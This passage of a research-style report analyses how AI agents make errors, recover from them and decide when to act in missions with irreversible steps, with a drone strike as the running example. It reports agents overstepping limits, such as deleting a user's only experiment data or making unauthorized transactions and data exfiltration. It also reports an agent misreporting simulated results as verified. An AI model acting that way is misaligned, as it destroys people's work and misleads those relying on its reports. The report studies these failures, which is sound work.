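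In this model, s depends on when the agent errs. If the agent has j chances left to repair an error before the commit step, the probability of repair is 1 − (1 − r)ʲ. At a recovery rate of 0.25, an agent that makes a misreading at step 4 has 25 chances to repair it and a 99.9% probability of doing so before the release. An agent that makes a misidentification at step 26 has three chances and a 57.8% probability. Late errors are therefore more dangerous, and in the strike mission the agent identifies the target late.

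Another weakness is that the model gives every error the same recovery rate, however long it has gone unnoticed. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, with a recovery rate of 0.45, and half are well hidden, with a rate of 0.05. The average over new errors is still 0.25, but the long-run chance of contamination is 25%, not 10.7%, because the hidden errors accumulate. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fit a model of the same family to agents' logs and warn that its results are meaningful only if statistical checks support the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state. A designer with such logs should run those checks before trusting any figure in the table.

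### Whether the hazard rate is constant

The formulas so far use one error rate from the first step to the last. A more general version gives each step its own hazard rate, the chance of failing there given no failure so far. If hₜ is the hazard rate at step t, the chance of getting through N steps is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ), with n = N

Mission risk depends on how the error rate changes, because commit steps occur at particular points in the mission. If the rate rises evenly from 0.5% at step 1 to 3.5% at step 40, the average is still 2%, but the chance of an error in at least one of the commit steps (20, 30 and 38) is 7.8%. If the rate falls evenly from 3.5% to 0.5%, that chance is 3.9%.

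Most of the evidence on this comes from software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts success half the time. The time horizon does not mean the agent can work alone for that long.

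Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the time a human would need. The 50% horizon then works like a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. For 99% success, a task could be only about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon, by the same arithmetic that gave 69 steps earlier. The 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

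In February 2026 he changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines break down or patients die:

S(t) = exp(−(t/L)ᵝ)

S(t) is the chance of succeeding at a task of length t, and L sets the time scale. The hazard rate stays constant during a task if the exponent β is 1, falls if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that β was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. He concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.

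Compared with a constant hazard rate, a declining rate with the same 50% horizon implies a higher chance of success on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower chance on shorter ones. If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, its 99% horizon is one minute and 44 seconds under a constant hazard rate, but only about six seconds under a Weibull curve with β at 0.6.

METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two are similar in the middle, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible to him before considering the data, but he says the data are not enough to tell which is right. The 99% end of the curve is the part that matters for a commit step such as releasing a bomb, because a 50% chance of being right would be unacceptable.

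In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) writes that nobody can estimate 99% horizons without much larger and better benchmarks, with about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. A simple calculation gives a similar number, since an agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 299 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because no agent could score 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

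A March analysis by METR (2026) shows that failures on easy tasks can distort the log-logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. The analyst changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could now drop more steeply. On held-out groups of related tasks, the Weibull curve predicted results about as well as the log-logistic.

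More fundamentally, none of these curves can show whether the hazard rate changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard rate of 10% per step and half have 1%, and neither rate ever changes. The average at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the remaining tasks are mainly easy ones and their average hazard rate is 2.2%, although no task has become safer. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

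Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a log-logistic or Weibull curve, however accurately it is measured, cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help detect such a change. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. If the rate rises within a task, the long run should succeed less often than both short runs do, and if it falls, more often.

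Zhao applied this test to two public sets of METR results, with 170 and 228 tasks. He found no evidence of a declining rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older set, comparisons between runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate. The newer set gave weaker support. The comparisons pointed to a rise for three of the five strong models he could test this way, but for none of ten when he used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are instead harder per minute, the results would look the same.

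A designer therefore has no good reason to assume that an agent is safer at step 30 because it got through the first 29. Calculating the risk with both a constant and a rising error rate is more prudent. Designers also cannot infer a drone agent's error rate from METR's software tasks. The January note reports that time horizons for visual computer use, which depends on interpreting images, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

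### Errors that share a cause

Errors at different steps are rarely independent. Glare on a camera can spoil every image on a flight, and an early misreading can mislead the agent at every later step. Such correlation does not always lower the chance of a perfect mission.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) write in *Beyond pass@1* that if each step fails independently with probability p, the variance of task success is greatest after 1/p steps. They add that correlated errors increase the variance further, and give this as a reason to expect reliability to fall disproportionately on longer tasks.

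The derivation is wrong. If P is the chance of success, the variance of a success-or-failure result is P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. If errors are independent and p is the error rate per step, the variance peaks after about 0.69/p steps. For an error rate of 1%, the peak is at 69 steps, not 100. The paper's expression is only an upper limit on the variance, and it peaks at a different number of steps.

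Correlation between errors can make a mission more likely to finish without any. Suppose glare affects one mission in ten and raises the error rate to 11% at every step, while the rate on the other missions is 1%. The average is still 2%. Without any repair, 60.3% of 40-step missions would be free of errors, compared with 44.6% if errors were independent, because more of the errors would fall in the same few missions.

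Errors at the three commit steps are just as concentrated in missions with glare. The chance of an error at one of these steps is 29.5% with glare and 3.0% without it. If the crew can recognise glare, a rule against taking commit steps in it would cut the share of missions with a permanent error from 5.6% to 2.7%, but the crew would have to call off one mission in ten.

The experiments in *Beyond pass@1* do not depend on the faulty derivation. Across 23,392 runs with ten models, the average score, which gave credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Task length alone is therefore a poor guide to risk, because its effect depends heavily on the type of work.

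Correlation between errors does more harm when one error makes later errors more likely, because the average error rate then rises too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting wrong answers into a model's history made its later answers less accurate. They also cite a programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Differences between files may explain part of that drop, since if one edit fails because a file is hard to edit, the next may well fail for the same reason.

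*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) measured the effect in chains of software tool calls, where each call used the previous result. In chains of six, a small open model made 57% of calls correctly when given a correct history, but 18% when it had to build on its own earlier results. Much of that drop comes from the scoring. After an error, the model could often still follow the rules, but applying them to a wrong number almost never produced the expected one. When a correct next step from the wrong number also earned credit, earlier errors reduced the model's accuracy by about 15%, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

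Shared causes of error also weaken checks that rely on repetition. Suppose three models each misidentify a target 2% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.12% of the time, close to the 0.1% that improved the strike mission so much. If a quarter of each model's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a blurred image, the majority is wrong at least 0.5% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues also distinguish independent from shared errors in language models. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, because the attempts went wrong in different ways. Majority voting does not help when the model lacks a fact, since every attempt then fails in the same way. Three copies of one model processing the same photograph are likely to share many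 of their errors.

### Risk across many missions

A risk that looks small for one mission can become likely for a fleet. If each mission has a probability u of permanent harm and missions are independent, the chance of at least one such event in M missions is

1 − (1 − u)ᴹ

With u at 0.1%, the chance of at least one permanent error over 1,000 missions is 63%. For the strike mission, the chance is about 95% even after the designer has cut new errors at the commit steps to 0.3% per mission, which gives an average of three such errors over 1,000 missions. At the original 5.9%, a permanent error is more likely than not within 12 missions.

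A commander who wants no more than a 5% chance of permanent harm in 1,000 missions must keep the risk per mission to about 1 in 19,500. Confirming a risk that low takes many tests, since showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below even 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a permanent error.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) concludes that an agent learning without anyone resetting its surroundings will inevitably end up in a state it cannot leave if it cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. That is true if the risk per step stays above some fixed level, but it need not be true if the risk keeps shrinking. If engineers halved the risk after every mission, starting from 0.1%, the total over any number of missions would stay below 0.2%. A fleet's long-term risk therefore depends on whether its operators learn from each failure and near miss. Replacing a lost drone restores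 the equipment but does not undo harm to people.

Mission outcomes in a fleet are not independent when every vehicle runs the same model. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average risk of 0.1% could therefore mean that each mission has a small chance of going wrong, or that one type of mission in a thousand goes wrong every time.

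If a fleet flies the same mission 1,000 times, there is a 63% chance of at least one permanent loss in the first case. In the second, there is a 99.9% chance of no losses and a 0.1% chance of losing all 1,000 vehicles, unless someone stops the flights. The expected number of losses is one in both cases, but in the second case grounding the fleet after the first loss would prevent the other 999. Grounding helps only if the vehicles fly one after another and someone learns the result of each flight before the next launch.

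## Measuring how often agents notice and repair their errors

The recovery rates in the mission calculations, such as 0.05 and 0.25 per step, were only examples. Most evidence on real rates comes from software agents, because their complete records let researchers find the step where a run went wrong and see what the agent did next.

### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 recorded runs. Agents worked in a Linux terminal in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. The team released a selection of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

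Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any path that could still solve the task. Steps where the agent only read something did not count. The annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

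About 1,120 runs had an identifiable first mistake, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that noticed had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in about one run in seven. Language models judged whether an agent had noticed. The paper describes its findings on recovery and detection as directional because the samples are fairly small. The figures exclude 588 runs that failed gradually, without one decisive mistake.

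The average combines very different results from two kinds of work. In software repair, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of the affected runs. In terminal work, they usually noticed their first mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of the affected runs. The overall figure is low mainly because most of the runs were terminal work, and an equal mix would have given about 45%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error the agent overlooked and a passing test confirms the repair. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same.

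Agents were also much more likely to make an error right after making one. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, a roughly 14-fold rise. In terminal work, the rate rose roughly 11-fold, from 5.3% to 58.1%. Difficult tasks probably explain some of the rise, as with the failed edits described earlier.

A step can be correct in itself while an earlier error remains, so the recovery rate cannot be calculated from these numbers by counting every correct step after a wrong one as a repair. About 84% of the failed runs in software and terminal work ended on a step that the annotators labelled correct.

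### A rough recovery rate per step

TRAVERSE measures recovery over a whole run, whereas the three-state model needs a chance per step. If an agent has k steps left after its mistake and recovers in a share R of runs, a constant recovery rate would be

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k)

The first mistake came on average at about step 12 of 35 in the benchmark's failed terminal runs, leaving some 22 steps after it, and at about step 18 of 28 in its failed software runs, leaving ten. The table applies the resulting rates to the 40-step strike mission, with the agent making new errors at 3% of steps.

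| | Terminal work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved despite a first mistake | 19% | 72% |
| Estimated recovery rate per step | 1% | 12% |
| Chance of contamination after 30 steps | 53% | 20% |
| Chance of repairing a misidentification made at step 26 before the release | 3% | 32% |

Both rates are well below the 0.25 used earlier, at which the agent would repair that misidentification 57.8% of the time.

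These estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The step counts come only from failed runs. Some agents that solved their task may have worked around the mistake without removing it, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low, because an agent that repaired its first mistake and then failed because of another counts as not having recovered. The terminal and software agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may recover more often.

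### Noticing an error without repairing it

Within each kind of work in TRAVERSE, agents that noticed the first mistake solved the task about as often as agents that did not, with a gap of no more than two percentage points. Making agents better at noticing their mistakes would therefore have done little to raise the recovery rate.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem in agents that operate desktop applications. They collected 619 failed runs from six agents and identified the decision that caused each failure. They rebuilt the state of the computer right after that decision and at intervals up to 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 test cases. Each agent resumed its own failed runs from these points, with a record of the earlier steps but no warning that anything was wrong, and had up to 100 more steps to finish.

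No agent recognised the inherited error in more than 44.0% of cases at any takeover point. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even when one success in three attempts counted as completion. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error, compared with 12.2% when it did not.

The errors that agents recognise may be the ones that are easier to repair, so the 3.4-point gap does not show that recognition raised success. One agent passed more than 31% of its runs in both groups, but no agent exceeded 25.5% in the main results, even with three attempts. The comparison must therefore use a different standard of success or a different set of runs. The safest reading is that most runs failed whether or not the agent recognised the error.

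General ability was a poor guide to error recognition. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of ordinary desktop tasks when given a clean starting state and three attempts, but it recognised at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. A buyer can therefore infer little from a high completion rate about what the agent will do after a mistake.

The median delay between the decision that caused a failure and the first explicit sign of it was 17 steps, and in 60% of the cases where a sign appeared, it came at the last step. With the median delay, an error at step 26 of the strike mission would become evident at step 43, after the drone has landed. An error would have to occur by step 13, before the search begins, to become evident by the bomb release at step 30. Assuming a constant recovery rate is too optimistic for errors like these, because the agent has almost no chance of repairing them in the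 first few steps after they occur.

Waiting longer also had a drawback, because the agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots. An agent that took control 25 steps after the mistake could no longer see the screen where the mistake was made. Between 20 and 25 steps, GPT-5.5's recognition rate rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. The two points include different failures, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is a reason to let a drone's agent keep the image it used for identification until the release, however many images follow.

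Training helped more with recognition than with repair. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful recovery. Afterward, it recognized 35.2% of its own earlier failures on average, up from 19.9%, but completed only 1.9% of tasks, up from 0.2%.

### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify some gyms, noted that the distances it had were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

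Agents tried to correct an error in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so the same problem came back in another form.

These numbers can't give a recovery rate, because the sample contained only failures and so excluded every run in which an agent repaired its error and went on to succeed. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no person checked a sample of it for agreement. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of cases, though the start of the error and the decisive mistake are defined differently.

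Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. The count of 35 overstates how often this repair would work for vehicles, because none of these agents changed a system outside its test environment, and restoring an agent's state would not return a drone to its earlier position.

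### Permanent damage in successful runs

Recovery matters less if agents avoid irreversible actions. Rahman and colleagues also searched their runs for unsafe actions, including runs where the agent solved the task. They used a keyword scan to find candidates, then had a language model read each run to judge whether the action was necessary and reversible. The search flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk.

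In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

Between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them.

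Of the 65 actions, 54% were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct. They counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from solving the task, and deleting somebody's experiment did not. Error rates measured against task success can therefore miss the harm that a mission designer most wants to count. If testers score a strike mission only by whether the bomb hit the right truck, they will count a run as a success even if the agent needlessly stranded the drone on the way home.

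Developers run their own tests and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI planted a user's changes and data in the agent's working environment and checked whether the agent could finish its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both models scored 0.44 when they also had to produce a correct result. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. OpenAI also reports that, in simulated use inside the company, Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

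OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a different test. Agents worked in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management software. Testers made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. These are some of the rates of unwanted outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol, with confirmation policy | Astra, with confirmation policy |
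|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

OpenAI's default confirmation policy is an instruction that lists when the agent must stop and ask the user. Astra is clearly better than Sol on this test. But Astra may still have taken irreversible actions despite scoring zero for destructive ones, since a settled payment or a leaked document can be as permanent as a deleted file. The published table also omits the number of trials, so readers cannot work out how high the true rate behind the 0.0% might be. OpenAI warns in the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

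Anthropic writes that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while it takes them. If so, teaching an agent to recognise such actions would not be enough to prevent them.

### From software to vehicles

None of these researchers tested a drone, boat or ground vehicle, and Rahman and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the patterns they found hold for agents with physical bodies. Still, the difference between software repair and terminal work suggests asking, for each type of error, what would reveal it and how soon.

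Errors about position, speed and battery charge are the easiest to detect. If the agent believes that the drone is 18 kilometres from base and the satellite receiver puts it at 21, ordinary software can detect the conflict without a language model. This check is rather like a software test, and it can run many times a second. Wang and colleagues' annotations also support this kind of check, since comparing the agent's beliefs with its surroundings would have caught the error in 41 of their 95 runs. The satellite check becomes unreliable if an enemy jams or falsifies the signal.

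The drone has no comparable instrument for detecting that the agent has misidentified an object, such as by choosing the wrong truck. Another camera image may be as blurred as the last, and the first unmistakable evidence of the error may be footage taken after the explosion. For identification errors, the 1% recovery rate from terminal work is therefore a more cautious starting estimate than the 12% rate from software repair.

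An agent controlling a vehicle also has less time to recover from an error. Hu and colleagues gave their agents up to 100 more steps to recover, and the computer waited between steps. In the strike mission, the agent has three turns between the end of identification and the release, and the drone keeps moving throughout.

In some ways, errors are easier to detect on a vehicle than in general computer work. A mission with 40 known steps is much narrower, so its designers can anticipate many of the likely errors and build a specific test for each. They can also measure how well those tests work before anyone arms the drone.

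### How many trials are enough

Suppose a drone completes n test missions without a permanent error. If the true failure rate is u and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − u)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After twenty missions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a team would need about 4,700 trials, instead of the 3,000 given earlier, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

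Every complete trial of a one-way drone destroys it. Testers can save most of the drones by fitting an inert charge, or by recording the agent's command to attack and then diverting the drone. These trials measure whether the agent makes the right decision, but the team still needs some destructive tests to check that the fuse, the diversion and the final approach work.

Making trials independent is harder than running many of them. Three thousand flights over the same field towards the same truck are closer to one trial repeated 3,000 times, and they provide little evidence about how the agent would respond to a tractor in fog. If the developer then updates the model, the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new model.

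Recovery rates are much easier to measure, because testers don't have to wait for a rare failure. They can place an error in the agent's history, such as a wrong target description, and count how often the agent repairs it before the release. If it does so in 30 of 100 varied missions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a 3% chance of repair from a 32% one. Hu and colleagues' method of restarting agents from their own real failures would be better still, because agents may spot planted errors more easily than their own. That method requires a simulator, since testers can't exactly recreate the air conditions, battery charge and moving truck that a real drone encountered.

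## Deciding whether to act now or wait for more information

Just before step 30 of the strike mission, the drone can release its bomb now or take another look and risk losing the target. Decision theorists compare such choices by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a correct action gains B, a wrong one costs H, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the action is right with probability p, its expected value is

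pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive only if

p > H/(H + B)

With B set at 1, the threshold rises with H as follows:

| Cost of a wrong action (H) | Act only if the probability of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83.3% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

The last two thresholds look close together, but the second allows only a tenth as much chance of error.

Permanence affects the threshold through H, the harm that remains after the best available repair. If the drone flies to the wrong waypoint, H is the battery charge used on the detour. If it bombs a farmer's tractor, no repair reduces the harm. An agent that is 90% sure may therefore be justified in flying towards an object but not in bombing it.

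### The value of keeping a choice open

The threshold compares acting now with never acting, but the agent can often wait, learn more and then decide. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the value of this third choice, as does work by the economist Claude Henry from the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A landowner can develop a piece of land now or later, and nobody can reverse the development. The later benefits are uncertain today, but the owner will know them before the second decision. Developing now settles both periods, while preserving the land leaves the owner free to choose later. The option value is what that freedom is worth:

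option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the later benefits of developing and preserving, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The first term comes from picking the better choice in each case, and the second from picking one choice for all cases, so the difference is never negative, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

A weapon release works the same way. Suppose the agent is right about its target with probability 0.9, B is 1 and H is 5. Waiting will settle whether the target is the right one, but the opportunity has only a 70% chance of remaining.

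| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with a permanent mistake | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 | 0.40 |
| Wait, then act only if the target is right | 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.63 |
| Act now, if a mistake could be undone free of charge | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 | 0.90 |

The agent's 90% confidence is above the 83.3% threshold, so acting now is better than never acting, but waiting is better than both. If mistakes can be corrected without loss, the agent should act at once. If the action is compensable, acting now is better than waiting as long as the loss from correcting a mistake is less than 2.7.

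If s is the chance that the opportunity survives the wait, acting now is better than waiting only when

p > H/(H + (1 − s)B)

If the opportunity has a 70% chance of surviving the wait (s = 70%), acting now is better only if the agent is more than 94.3% sure. Because the agent is only 90% sure, s would have to be below 44% for acting now to be better.

Waiting has this value only if it brings information. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In the example, waiting without learning anything would be worth 0.7 × 0.40, or 0.28. Delay alone therefore reduces the expected value by 0.12, and the information adds 0.35. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applies the same comparison to companies, which should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it costs more than the expected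 value of the information.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, prove a similar rule for longer sequences of decisions, in which information improves while opportunities expire. If an action will remain available, a decision-maker can safely postpone it when the expected gain from information is at least as large as the loss from delay. In their simulated warehouse, postponing every order that could wait was optimal while the surcharge for late orders was small. Once the surcharge passed about 0.54 per unit, ordering early was better in some situations.

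Another look seldom settles a question completely. Suppose it gives the right answer with the same probability whether or not the target is the right one, and its errors are independent of the earlier evidence:

| Accuracy of the next look | Value of waiting (acting now is worth 0.40) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.34 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the look is at least 77% accurate. Below 64%, the look has no value, because even an unfavourable result would leave the agent's confidence above the 83.3% threshold for acting, so it would act anyway.

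### When to stop looking

An agent that can look many times needs a rule for stopping. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed the standard one. After each observation, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observations so far would be if one hypothesis were true than if the other were. The test continues until the ratio crosses one of two limits:

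upper limit = (1 − β)/α  lower limit = β/(1 − α)

For a drone, α could be the accepted chance of mistaking a tractor for a truck, and β the accepted chance of rejecting a real truck.

Suppose an image classifier labels 80% of truck images and 20% of tractor images "truck", and labels the rest "tractor". Each "truck" label multiplies the likelihood ratio of truck to tractor by four, and each "tractor" label divides it by four. If α, the allowed chance of accepting a tractor, is 1% and β, the allowed chance of rejecting a truck, is 5%, the thresholds for the ratio are 95 and about 0.05. The software therefore accepts the target once "truck" labels lead by four and rejects it once "tractor" labels lead by three. This takes an average of 6.5 images for a truck and five for a tractor. A test with a fixed number of images would need ten to stay within the same error limits. Wald and Wolfowitz proved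 in 1948 that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The ratio reflects only the evidence from the images, so the designer must combine it with how common such trucks are. If one vehicle in 20 in the area is a truck of the right kind, the odds start at 1 to 19. Four "truck" labels in a row then raise the probability to 93%, which is still below the 94.3% required in the earlier example.

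Wald's test has no deadline, so a drone's battery can run out before the test reaches a decision. Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016), in *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?*, study a military searcher who receives unreliable tips about where an attacker is hiding and must act before the attack, which may come at any moment. With two possible locations, the best policy is to strike once the probability that the attacker is at one of them crosses a threshold. The threshold rises with the reliability of the tips, because the next tip is then more useful. It falls as the attack becomes more damaging or more imminent.

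With more than two locations, no single probability threshold works for deciding when to strike. In one example, the searcher should strike a location with a 31.6% probability but wait when the two leading locations are tied at 36.6% each. A drone choosing among several similar trucks faces the same difficulty, so its software should also consider how far ahead the leading candidate is.

Atkinson and his co-authors also tested a simple rule that compares acting now with waiting for exactly one more tip. Across 84,000 three-location scenarios, its loss was within 1% of the optimum on average. It did worst when an attack was unlikely and not very damaging, because waiting for several more tips could then be worthwhile even though waiting for one was not.

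### Looks that share an error

The calculation for the truck assumed independent errors, but repeated images often share a cause of error, such as glare. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a common approximation for how many independent observations N correlated ones are worth:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by one model are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. At a correlation of 0.85, four images of the truck are worth about 1.1. Software that treated them as independent would put the odds at 256 to 1, when they are closer to 5 to 1.

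Repeated judgments by AI models can be highly correlated. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict people's votes, and Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the group that the model represented worst. Using different models only partly solves this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the votes of ten models judging the same material carried as much evidence as those of about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found an even greater loss of independent evidence.

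A drone can get better evidence by moving. *AeroBelief* (2026) simulated searches in which the correlation was 0.85 and found that penalizing repeated low-value views raised the share of targets confirmed from 61% to 71%, with fewer observations. In another test, a fault made the first eight observations positive although no target was there, and the search software confirmed a false target in 57 of 128 tasks. Adding a negative control, a check that should come back empty if the sensor is working, reduced this to zero, but it also lowered correct confirmations in ordinary tasks from 71% to 65%. That loss would usually be worth accepting before a bomb release, where H is large, but not before a change of course.

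*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds that delay is best when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and little is lost by waiting. It adds that a decision-maker may benefit from moving to where observations are clearer. For a drone, a new angle, a different sensor, or a combination of checks that fail for different reasons may therefore be more useful than several more images from the same position.

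### Whether the stated probability is right

These calculations all depend on p, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 targets it gives 90% confidence are correct. If only 75 are correct, acting now in the earlier example is worth −0.50 instead of 0.40, while waiting is still worth about 0.53.

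To calibrate a model, testers record the probabilities it outputs over many varied trials and replace each with how often the predicted outcome occurred. For a threshold as high as 99.9%, they again need thousands of trials.

Even a calibrated model may not act on its own estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) on choices with the same kind of threshold. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. Then they gave it the same evidence and the penalty for each of the two possible errors, and asked for a probability and a decision.

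When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Adding the costs to the prompt also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond random variation, although the evidence had not changed. Some prompts left out a cost that the decision required, and the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of cases. Further training reduced all three problems, but less reliably when the researchers described the costs in an unfamiliar way.

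Larger models are more coherent, according to earlier work that Yamin and colleagues cite. But a vehicle's onboard models may well be small, as they were in the Fury demonstration. A simple precaution is to ask the model only for a probability, before it receives any information about the stakes, and have ordinary software calibrate that probability and compare it with the threshold.

### When an agent should abstain

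If waiting is often worth more than acting, an agent should be able to stop without failing its task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current incentives discourage stopping, because many benchmarks give an agent full credit for a lucky guess and none for a justified question. They use the term "compliance bias" for the resulting incentive to proceed when it isn't justified.

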